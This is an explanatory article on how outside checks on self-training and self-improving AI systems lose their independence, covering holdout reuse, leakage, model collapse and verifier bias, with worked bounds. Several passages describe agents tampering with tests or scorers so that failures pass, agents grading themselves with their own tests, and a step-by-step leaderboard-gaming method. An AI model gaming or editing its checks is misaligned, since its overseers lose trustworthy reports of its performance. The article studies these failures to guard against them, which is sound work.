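# Frozen Verifiers, Held-Out Data and Protected Tests: How Independent Checks on Self-Improving Systems Lose Their Independence

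## Why a system that learns from its own outputs needs an outside check

Some computer systems learn partly from their own outputs. A language model can train on answers it wrote earlier, and a programming agent can rewrite its own code. A medical risk score can prompt treatments that alter the records used to fit its next version. A measure of success taken from inside such a loop can rise while the system gets no better, or gets worse. Their operators therefore rely on outside evidence, such as a fixed marking procedure, data kept out of training, and tests the system cannot change. That evidence can also lose its independence, sometimes with no outward sign.

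### Three systems that learn from themselves

A self-training loop is the repeated retraining of a model on data that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built one for mathematics. Their procedure has the model attempt each problem many times, takes the most common final answer as the correct one, and rewards every attempt that reached it. Nobody supplies the true answers. Early in training, accuracy on unseen problems climbed about as fast as it did with true answers. On one large problem collection, longer training then sent the self-assigned reward sharply up while accuracy on unseen problems collapsed, and the model ended by giving nearly the same final answer whatever the question. The optimisation had worked perfectly well: attempts that always give one answer always agree, so they earn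 the maximum reward. (In a related loop each generation of a model trains on text from the generation before, and rare material can disappear along the way, which researchers call model collapse.)

A self-improving agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that repeatedly rewrites its own code, rules or prompts and keeps the versions that pass some check. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own tools and working methods while the underlying language model stays the same. Each new version attempts tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, and versions with higher scores are more likely to become parents of later versions. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, whose tasks are changes to existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

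In the third kind of system, the output affects later training data through other people's actions. Scotland's health service computes a score called SPARRA, which estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months, for almost the whole population. General practitioners can see the score and act on it. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, fitted version 4 to records from years in which version 3 was already in use. Suppose version 3 links some factor to high risk and doctors follow patients with that factor more closely. Fewer of those patients then have emergency admissions, so the factor looks harmless in the new records, and a score fitted to those records underestimates its risk. As a precaution, Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the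 version 3 and version 4 scores.

The distortion can also run the other way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. The patients go without it and die, and the model, retrained on their records, puts the survival chance of such patients at zero. The new records agree with the old prediction because the prediction helped cause the deaths.

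### Why agreement with oneself is not news

Suppose a pupil answers twenty arithmetic questions and then copies those answers out as the answer key. The mark is twenty out of twenty whether seventeen answers were right or only four, so a parent who sees only the mark learns nothing about the pupil's arithmetic. Worse, if the pupil later corrects a mistake, the mark drops to nineteen because the corrected answer no longer matches the key.

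*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) states the same point mathematically. Let Q be the probability distribution over texts that a model produces, and let R be the distribution of a successor trained on samples from Q. The successor's expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The first term, the entropy of Q, is fixed. The second measures how far R departs from Q; it is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor under this objective is therefore an exact copy. Zenil and colleagues add that further computation on the same data can still be useful, since it can bring out consequences that were already there but hard to reach. But by a separate theorem, the data-processing inequality, no processing of a set of observations can yield more information about the thing observed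 than was already in the observations and existing background knowledge.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, turn this into a limit on decisions. Consider an acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether a proposed new version replaces the current one, and suppose it sees only evidence available to the agent itself. Let α be its chance of rejecting a version that is no worse than the current one, and β its chance of accepting one that is worse. Then

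α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV (total variation) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one observable event. In the pupil's case the evidence looks the same either way, TV is zero, and the two error rates add up to at least one, which is no better than tossing a coin. If TV were 0.9, the sum could fall as low as 0.1. The limit is conditional, as Guo and colleagues stress, and it leaves room for self-produced evidence that does carry information.

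When a model answers a problem thirty times, taking the most common answer can bring out knowledge that single attempts express only some of the time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that the effect of wrong votes on training depends on how they are distributed. Training adds up corrections from many problems into one change to the model, so errors peculiar to single problems largely cancel, while errors that lean the same way accumulate. The direction of learning survived when the experimenters flipped up to 30% of true labels at random, but not when they flipped the same share by a common rule. They call their result "a criterion rather than a guarantee", and training on true answers still gave better results.

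Errors may not stay scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to match. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the vote for it. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for the full collapse, in which a slight bias common to all problems can grow during training, given enough problems, until the model gives them all the same answer. In the experiments reported in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of self-made labels fell steadily before the collapse. Removing the wrong labels stabilized training, but identifying them required the true answers, which a self-training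 loop lacks.

An outside source of evidence does not have to be human. A chess program can generate every game it learns from, but the rules of chess still determine who won. Zenil and colleagues use this example to distinguish a loop that generates its own training material from one that also judges its own results. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that in the second kind of loop, models and their evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stalls or declines.

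### The checks

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a system's output, such as a test suite, an answer key, a trained model, a proof checker or a person. A learned judge is a trained model used as a verifier. Learned judges include reward models, which produce the scores used in training, and language models that grade answers. A frozen verifier is not changed while the system it judges is being improved.

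A held-out set, or holdout, is data that developers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. For a system already in use, the term also means a set of cases that the system must leave alone, because hiding the data is not enough. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Nobody computes the score for women in the holdout, and doctors treat them by ordinary best practice. Their records show what happens without the score, so statisticians can fit a new version to those records. However, these women go without whatever benefit the score brings.

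A protected test suite is a set of tests that the system being judged cannot edit and, in the stricter form, cannot read. Protected tests, frozen verifiers and held-out data are all used to estimate deployment performance, which is how well the system works in real use. Each one only samples that performance, so a score on any of them can differ from it.

### What independence consists of

A check is independent when its verdict can go against the system. This requires that the system did not write the check, has not learned from it, and does not share its errors.

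An exam is not an independent check if the pupil writes the answer key. A teacher can write the exam instead, but if the teacher reuses last year's exam and the pupil has already seen it, a full mark may show only that the pupil remembers the answers. Even a new exam that no pupil has seen can fail as a check if the teacher and pupil both learned from a textbook with a misprinted formula. The teacher will in good faith mark the wrong answer as correct, so the mark won't show whether the pupil knows the right formula.

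None of these devices secures all three conditions. Protecting the tests stops the system from rewriting them, but if the system wrote them, it is still graded against its own answers. A held-out set prevents the system from learning from the check only while the set stays hidden. Freezing a verifier keeps the standard fixed, which is important for comparing versions over time, but a frozen copy of a model is still a poor judge of that model because it has the same blind spots. The third condition, that the check not share the system's mistakes, is the hardest to secure by restricting access, because two systems can learn the same mistake from the same training data without any contact.

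### How checks lose it

Adaptive reuse means using the same held-out set again after its earlier results have influenced what developers test next. Each result reveals a little about the set, so a long enough search can find versions of the system that perform well on those particular cases but not on others.

Leakage, or contamination, happens when test questions, answers or close copies of them reach the system through its training data or while it is taking the test.

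Tampering means changing the tests, the scorer or the environment they run in so that a failing result is recorded as a pass. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to do this without working on its assigned task.

A check can be wrong in the same places as the system it checks. The obvious case is a learned judge built from the same data as the model it grades. Agents that write their own tests can also build the same mistaken assumption into both their work and the tests.

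A check ages when it stays the same but becomes less accurate because the world, or the system it judges, has changed. A system that learned from old data can keep passing a test with an equally old answer key, because both are outdated in the same way. A test can also become too easy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built a self-improving system whose evaluators change at set intervals. They report that under a fixed evaluation, their search stalled once every candidate looked about equally good.

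One project can face several of these problems at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same benchmark, SWE-bench, for all 80 rounds of its search, and Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is likely to be in the underlying models' training data. They therefore took the agent that had done best on SWE-bench and also tested it on Polyglot, a second benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, which is decent evidence that much of the gain was real.

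A check can be flawed from the start even if it is still independent. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, testing a medical model on held-out data from the same source as its training data almost always overstates how well it will do in practice. This happens even if no patient records leak and nobody reuses the test set, because the data is too narrow. One way to distinguish a faulty check from a leaked one is to try it on a system that has never encountered it, since a leaked check can still judge that system fairly but a faulty one can't. Detecting a check that has aged requires a different comparison, with fresh data. A faulty check needs repair, but a leaked one needs to be replaced, and the replacement better isolated. In a long loop the two problems can make each other worse, since a loophole that no human programmer would stumble on becomes a serious defect once an agent has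 tried thousands of edits against it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorists can show what must happen if certain assumptions hold. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that a risk score repeatedly refitted to the results of its own use may settle at a value where it predicts its own effect, or may alternate forever between two values. Which happens depends on how strongly people respond to the score, and no theorem can determine that for a given health service. Results for simple models also don't automatically carry over to large ones. Ding's theory did well in simulations of its own equations, but when applied to a small neural network it underestimated how often collapse would occur, and its yes-or-no forecasts were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

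Controlled experiments are the best source of evidence on causes, because the researchers hold the true answers and can change one thing at a time, such as whether an agent sees its test scores. They are weaker evidence on the size of an effect, since an effect measured on video games or school mathematics may be larger or smaller in a commercial product. The researchers' own measure of the truth is also a finite sample. Guo and colleagues, for example, record a case in which a candidate did better on their hidden audit but worse in the separate evaluation that represented real use.

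Records of checks in use are larger and messier than experiments, and much harder to interpret. Once everyone receives a risk score, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a warning system for septic shock may look less accurate after its introduction because doctors heeded the warnings and prevented the shock. Someone reading only the record could mistake that success for the system becoming outdated. Good accuracy figures can also mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses the case in which a model stays accurate after deployment while its use harms patients. Randomly assigning some hospitals to use a model and others to do without it would settle many such questions, but these trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

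## What theory says about using the same held-out set many times

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's accuracy the first time developers use it. Once they use its scores to choose later candidates (adaptive reuse), its estimates are no longer unbiased. But if developers decide in advance how they will reuse the set, they can use a formula to calculate how many cases it needs for its scores to stay close to the candidates' true accuracy.

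### Why the first score is fair and later ones are not

Suppose developers finish a classifier and then test it on n held-out cases drawn at random from the population where it will be used. On average, its score equals its true accuracy, the chance that it gets a random case right. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of the score differing from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Both results assume that the developers settled on the classifier before anyone looked at the cases.

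Each score is therefore true accuracy plus luck. If two candidates are both right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, luck typically moves each one's score on a 1,000-case test set by about 1.4 points. Developers who keep the higher scorer keep the luckier one, and its score averages about 70.8%. If they pick the best of 100 such candidates, the winner's score averages about 73.6%, although all 100 are equally accurate.

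Choosing the best candidate from a finished list is the milder problem, because the list doesn't depend on the test results. In adaptive reuse, the candidates do depend on them, because the developers build each new version on the last winner, carry over whatever in it happened to suit those 1,000 cases, and choose by score again. After a few rounds, the candidate depends on the held-out cases even though nobody trained on them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that each test would be valid if the earlier results were fixed numbers, but those results came from the same data, so the set is no longer a fresh sample for the next candidate.

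### How many cases are enough

Let T be the number of candidates, ε the largest error the developers will tolerate in a score, and δ the probability they will accept that at least one of the T scores is off by more than ε.

If they write all T candidates before seeing a result, each score has a risk of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one misses cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks (statisticians call this the union bound). Setting the sum to δ and solving for n gives

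n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

Because T sits inside a logarithm, extra candidates cost little. But the union bound adds up risks over a list, and the list has to exist before the data are drawn. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, point out that the formula fails once developers see results, since each candidate may then depend on what the set revealed about the one before. Drawing a fresh set for every candidate solves this. Each set has to be as large as the formula above requires, so the total is

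n ≥ T·ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

A cheaper solution exists if developers learn only whether each candidate passed. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, use it in a tool that tests every new version of a model automatically. Assume that the developer's next candidate depends only on the starting point and the verdicts so far. There is then one possible first candidate. There are two possible second candidates, one for each verdict on the first, then four possible third candidates, and so on. The whole tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 candidates, which is fewer than 2^T. The developer will build only T of them, but the tree as a whole does not depend on the held-out cases, so the union bound applies to it. Replacing T by 2^T in the first formula gives

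n ≥ (T·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

For 100 candidates, a tolerance of two percentage points (ε = 0.02) and a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), the formulas give these sizes:

| How the candidates arise | Held-out cases needed |
|---|---|
| All 100 written before any result is known, one shared set | about 10,400 |
| Each written after accept-or-reject verdicts on the earlier ones, one shared set | about 91,300 |
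| Each written with full knowledge of earlier results, a fresh set every time | about 1.04 million in total |

With any of these sizes, there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores are within two points of their true values. The 10,400 cases are enough only if developers see no results until they finish the last candidate. Renggli and colleagues ensure this by emailing the verdicts to an address that the developers can't open. With 91,300 cases, nearly nine times as many, developers can react to every verdict. The 1.04 million cases are divided into 100 separate sets of about 10,400, one for each test, and developers may study each set as closely as they like after it is used.

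If developers write their list of candidates in advance, doubling it from 100 to 200 means the test needs about 870 more cases. Under adaptive reuse, each verdict doubles the list of possible candidates, so every further test adds about 870 cases. In all three formulas, the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance ε, so making the tolerance five times tighter takes 25 times as many cases. In an example from Renggli and colleagues with 32 adaptive tests and a risk of one in 10,000, tightening the tolerance from five points to one raises the number of labels needed from 6,279 to 156,955. Their tool counts the tests and raises an alarm when the set has reached its limit. The developers then receive the old set for their own use, and someone has to supply a new one.

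More detailed feedback makes the tree branch faster. If a test can return any of m different replies, the T·ln 2 term becomes roughly T·ln m. Hubis and colleagues work through an example with five possible signals, ten candidates, a one-point tolerance and a 1% risk. The test set needs about 108,000 cases, compared with 38,000 if the candidates were fixed in advance and 380,000 in total with a fresh set for each candidate. An exact score on n cases can take n + 1 values. By the same counting argument, testing the 100 candidates in the table with exact scores would take about 1.8 million cases, which is more than fresh sets would use.

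Rejections, by contrast, can add almost nothing to the number of cases needed. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, consider a scientist who tests one hypothesis after another, learns only "true" or "false" each time, and stops at the first success. Until then every reply is "false", so the scientist could in principle have written down the whole sequence of hypotheses beforehand by assuming that each one would fail. The tree then has only one path, and 10,400 cases are again enough for 100 hypotheses. A development team that retires its set at the fifth acceptance needs about 27,300.

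### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Competitions in machine learning commonly publish the test questions, withhold the answers, and show each participant a score after every submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant can rise on such a leaderboard without studying the problem at all. For yes-or-no questions, the method is to

1. submit many lists of random answers and note the scores;
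2. discard every list that scored below one half;
3. submit the majority vote of the remaining lists, question by question.

A random list that scored above one half agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. The advantage on any one question is tiny, but it grows when many such lists are combined by vote. After k random lists, the final submission's leaderboard accuracy exceeds one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of questions behind the leaderboard. With 4,000 questions, 400 random lists are enough to raise the displayed accuracy to about 57%. The same submission is right half the time on questions outside the leaderboard.

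The first 400 scores in this example are unbiased, since the participant could have written all the lists in advance. Only the last submission, which uses the earlier results, has a misleading score. A single adaptive step can therefore produce a misleading score if it draws on enough earlier results. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. The competition host Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place, which is much too fine to help.

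An analyst can overfit a holdout set without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who follows a common routine of finding the variables that correlate with the outcome in the training data, confirming them on the holdout, and combining the confirmed ones into a classifier. They generated 10,000 variables and a random outcome unrelated to any of them. With 10,000 holdout cases and 500 selected variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

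### Thresholdout: answer from the training data where possible

Dwork and colleagues proposed placing a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may examine the training data freely but can question the holdout only through this program, which they call Thresholdout. A question is any quantity that can be averaged over cases, such as the accuracy of a particular classifier. For each question, Thresholdout

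1. computes the average on the training set and on the holdout;
2. compares the gap between the two with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise;
3. returns the training average if the gap is below the threshold, so that the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree;
4. otherwise returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.

When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

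The noise makes the replies differentially private, which means that swapping any one case in the holdout for another barely changes the probability of any reply. Computer scientists first devised this property to protect personal records. Here it prevents an analyst from tailoring a candidate to the particular cases in the holdout, whatever the analyst calculates from the replies. The resulting theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer lies within ε of the truth until B questions have overfitted the training data. Questions fixed in advance require a holdout of on the order of ln(T/δ)/ε² cases, where T is the number of questions, and this guarantee requires roughly √B times as many. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit.

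In the simulation with the random outcome, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50%. When the experimenters made 20 of the variables slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the experimenters used a smaller threshold and a different kind of noise than the theorem assumes. The theorem's constants are far too large for ordinary use. For 100 questions, a two-point tolerance and a 5% risk, the theorem requires about 35 million cases even with a budget of one, while a million cases would be enough to use a fresh set for each question. The theorem shows how the number of cases needed grows when the number of questions is enormous, but it is of little help to a team with a hundred questions.

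Hardt and Ullman, and Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions if the questioner knows the true distribution and a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Thresholdout is compatible with this result because it takes most of its answers from the training data and stops after too many of those answers have failed to match the held-out data.

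### The Ladder: report only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt avoid the limit by guaranteeing accuracy only for the best submission so far, which they argue is all a leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best score it has displayed and a step size η. If a new submission beats that score by more than η, the Ladder displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so a participant sees the same number whether the entry was slightly better or much worse.

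The proof again counts possible histories. Scores run from 0 to 1 and each displayed improvement exceeds η, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions arrive. A list of when those improvements happened and what their values were describes everything the leaderboard has revealed. A larger η reveals less but makes the displayed scores coarser. With the best choice of η, the error after T submissions is at most on the order of (log(Tn)/n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that shows exact scores, the random-guess method can force an error on the order of √(T/n), which grows much faster with T.

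Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log T/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many cases at that rate and eight times as many under the Ladder's guarantee. A randomised version of the Ladder in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reduces the error to about 1/n^0.4, so halving it takes a little under six times as many cases. The remaining gap to the lower bound may be hard to close, because *Climbing a shaky ladder* also proves that any further improvement would improve the best known bounds for answering adaptive questions in general.

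Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version with no step size to choose. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. This version withstood the random-guess method on 4,000 labels, but the theorem does not cover it, and Blum and Hardt describe its significance test as mainly heuristic.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a way to defeat this kind of Ladder when data are scarce. Their simulated participant has 1,000 candidate variables and submits a separate model for each. Most submissions leave the displayed score unchanged, but the last one to change it must contain a variable that fits the leaderboard cases well. The participant keeps that variable, submits models that pair it with each of the others, keeps the pair that last changed the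 score, and continues adding variables in this way. The simulation split 120 cases about equally between training, leaderboard and final scoring, and shuffled the outcomes so that no variable truly predicted them. After ten rounds the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4, but the expected error on the final cases was about 1, no better than always guessing the average.

The result shows that announcing only the improvements still reveals which changes fit the hidden cases. This is consistent with the Ladder's theorem, which gives no useful guarantee for about 40 leaderboard cases and thousands of submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose displaying a score averaged over random resamplings of the leaderboard cases, which blurs the small jumps. The organiser must choose how much to blur, since participants also need a score clear enough to guide honest work.

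### Choosing successors for a self-improving agent

A self-improving agent that submits version after version to the same acceptance gate is reusing a held-out set adaptively, even if it never sees a score, because any rule that uses the scores to decide which version survives also determines what the next proposal builds on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, higher-scoring versions were more likely to become parents, so each round passed on more information about the benchmark than a single accept-or-reject verdict would.

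Guo and colleagues, who studied agents that edit their own tests, used a hidden external audit to compare each proposed version with the current one. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, agrees with separating the audit from the agent's tests but argues that secrecy alone does not make a reused audit valid. Suppose the audit reuses one task, drawn secretly from 100, and the agent proposes 100 programs that each solve a different single task. Considered alone, each program has a 1% chance of passing. But each rejection rules out one task, so the next program's chance rises to 1 in 99, then 1 in 98, and one of the 100 programs is certain to pass. The audit therefore accepts a program that fails 99% of the tasks, although nobody revealed the secret task.

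Instead of relying on secrecy, Lu sets a condition on each decision. Whatever has happened so far in the run, the probability that decision i accepts a version that fails the improvement criterion must be at most δᵢ. The probability of at least one such mistake in the whole run is then at most the sum of the δᵢ. Rejected proposals also use up this error budget, because each was an opportunity for a mistake. With three independent chances to accept a bad version, each with a probability of one in four, the chance of accepting it at least once is 58%. Good average accuracy is not enough for a judge to satisfy the condition, because the judge may be unreliable on the particular proposals the agent comes to make.

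One way to meet the condition is fresh paired evaluation. Before each decision, the operators fix the proposed version, the current version, the number of tasks m, the gain τ that they require, and an allowance b for differences between the evaluation and real use. Both versions then attempt the same m new tasks. Each task yields a difference in score between −1 and 1, and the gate accepts the proposal only if the average difference exceeds

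τ + b + √(2·ln(1/δᵢ) / m).

The square root allows for bad luck in the draw of tasks. Lu checks a small case exactly, with 16 tasks, a 5% risk, τ and b both zero, and no ties. The new version must win at least 13 of the 16 tasks, and one no better than the old version does so about 1.1% of the time.

Realistic gains are smaller and take far more tasks to confirm. Suppose operators expect 100 proposals, accept a total risk of 5%, and want the gate to accept any version that leads by more than four points on the tasks. With τ and b at zero, they need about 9,500 fresh tasks per proposal, or 950,000 in all. This is close to the 1.04 million in the table because two scores that are each accurate to two points give a difference accurate to four. For a run with no planned end, Lu suggests halving δᵢ at every decision, which keeps the total risk finite, but the hundredth proposal then needs about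 90,000 tasks. Shrinking δᵢ more slowly would require fewer.

Two of the conditions are easy to break. The operators have to fix m beforehand, because a gate that keeps adding tasks until the proposal passes is more likely to accept it by chance. They also need evidence for b from outside the evaluation. Lu gives the extreme example of an evaluation that always reports the maximum gain while performance in real use falls as far as possible. Adding fresh tasks then only strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong answer. No score can exceed the correct allowance, which is 2, so a gate using it would rightly never accept.

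A reused audit can still be useful. An operator who releases only accept-or-reject verdicts and has enough cases can supply the missing proof by counting possible histories, as Renggli and colleagues do. The proof requires that the audit reveal nothing else. An error message or a list of failed tests would add to the histories that must be counted, and a base model already trained on the audit's answers would invalidate the proof before the first proposal. Experiments are needed to show whether agents exploit the audit scores they are shown.

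### What worst-case theorems leave open

These guarantees hold even if the analyst uses every reply in the most damaging way possible. A set with fewer cases than the formula requires has no guarantee, but its scores may still be accurate. A team that tests 100 versions on 10,000 cases cannot learn from these theorems whether its best score is five points too high or barely too high.

Reuse may do less damage in practice, because many branches of the tree hold nearly identical candidates and many models fail on the same cases. Chance then moves their scores together, so picking the highest score exploits less of it. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the holdout only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. When they re-scored a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions, they found little overfitting for their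 algorithm to prevent. But the analyst whom Dwork and colleagues simulated was also following ordinary practice, and scored 63% on pure noise. The difference is that this analyst combined many weak signals that the holdout itself had confirmed. An agent that tries thousands of small edits and keeps whatever raises its score does much the same, so the mild results from human competitions may not carry over to it.

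The theorems also assume that the held-out cases are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will work. Hubis and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that the population does not change over time and that developers' decisions do not alter it. If the answer key is wrong or the population has shifted, even 1.04 million fresh cases will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

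## What theory says about retraining a model on outputs that a frozen verifier accepts

Developers can use a verifier to choose training data as well as to grade finished candidates. The model produces outputs, the verifier accepts some of them, and the next version learns from those. Theory predicts that this loop often improves the model at first and then makes it agree with the verifier, even where the verifier is wrong.

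### Collapse without a verifier

A self-training loop can lose material even if each version copies the previous one as faithfully as it can. An expression that appears in one sentence in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 sentences. If it doesn't appear, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never use it again. Model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, begins this way, and the outputs become more and more alike as it continues.

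Zenil and colleagues calculate how fast diversity declines in a simple model whose output probabilities are the frequencies observed in N samples from the previous model. Diversity here is the chance that two random outputs differ. Each round removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity, so with 100 samples per round, half of it is gone after 69 rounds.

Most of the damage comes from throwing the old data away. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the known results for a model that fits a bell curve to its data. The variance shrinks to zero if each round's samples replace the earlier data, but levels off if developers add them to the earlier data, including the original real data. With 100 samples per round, it settles on average at 98.4% of its original value. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative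 Ecosystems* (2026) also recommends adding to the original data rather than replacing it.

Mixing fresh real data into every round gives less uniform results. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small share of synthetic data did significant damage in some studies, while in others the mixture avoided collapse completely. In a formula from Zenil and colleagues, which ignores sampling error, the model's initial error eventually disappears even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains permanently.

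Keeping the old synthetic data limits the decline, but it gives the model no direction in which to improve. A verifier can supply one.

### A verifier whose centre is slightly off

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a linear model, in which each data point follows y = x·θ* + noise. Here x is a list of known inputs and θ* is the list of true coefficients that the model has to estimate. The verifier's knowledge of θ* takes the form of a ball with centre θ_c and radius r. The truth lies somewhere inside the ball, and its distance from the centre is the verifier's bias. The verifier accepts a data point if

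|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and σ_c is an allowance for noise. In other words, y has to be close enough to the value that the centre predicts, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The verifier answers only yes or no, and never reveals its centre or radius.

The loop starts from an estimate based on real data. In each round,

1. the model generates new values of y from its current estimate, with random noise;
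2. the verifier accepts or rejects each one;
3. a new estimate, fitted to the accepted points alone, replaces the old one.

Suppose the model estimates a single coefficient whose true value is 1.0. The verifier's centre is 1.2, and the model's first estimate is 0.5. In each round, the model generates numbers that scatter around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts those within 2 of its centre, between −0.8 and 3.2, and their average becomes the next estimate. If each round produces enough numbers for sampling error to be negligible, the estimates are as follows.

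| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

At first the verifier rejects far more low numbers than high ones, which raises the average towards the true value. By round five the average has passed the true value, but it keeps rising because the verifier still rejects more low numbers than high ones. It stops at 1.2, where the verifier rejects equal amounts of both.

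An operator who watched only the acceptance rate would see nothing wrong, because it rises from 90% at the start to just over 95% at the end and keeps rising through all the rounds in which the error grows. The operator would need other evidence, such as held-out real data, to find out that round five was the time to stop.

Yi and colleagues prove the general result that, after k rounds, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's centre is at most ρ^(2k) times its starting value, plus a sampling error that vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The factor ρ is less than 1, and in the example it is 0.77, so each round removes at least 23% of the remaining distance.

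Making the verifier stricter changes how quickly the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. If the verifier accepted only numbers within 1 of its centre, the estimate would be 1.00 after one round, 1.14 after two and 1.18 after three, and would still converge to 1.2. If the verifier were centred on the true value, the estimate would converge to that value instead. Even then, one round would not be enough, however many outputs the model generated, because the accepted outputs still reflect the error in the current estimate.

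The theorem shows that a model need not collapse when a verifier filters its training data, even if no real data enter the loop after the start. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. But the verifier has to reject errors in both directions. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only numbers that are too high, the estimate keeps reaching new lows without limit, because each round removes high numbers but never low ones.

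### When a round of filtering helps

In the example, the loop ends 0.2 from the truth wherever it starts, so it improves a model that was off by 0.5 and worsens one that was off by 0.1. Yi and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias, because the filter removes some of the random error in the starting estimate but adds a systematic error of its own.

For a single coefficient and noise with variance 1, an estimate from n₀ real observations has a mean squared error of 1/n₀. After one round with a very large number of accepted outputs, the error is approximately

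b² + v²/n₀,

where b is the shift that the verifier would cause in an estimate that was exactly right, and v, which is less than 1, is the fraction of the outputs' variance that survives the filter. For the verifier in the table, b is about 0.046 and v about 0.77. With 100 real observations, one round lowers the error from 0.0100 to about 0.0080. With 1,000 real observations, the same round raises it from 0.0010 to about 0.0027. So a verifier can be good enough to help a model with little data but not one with plenty.

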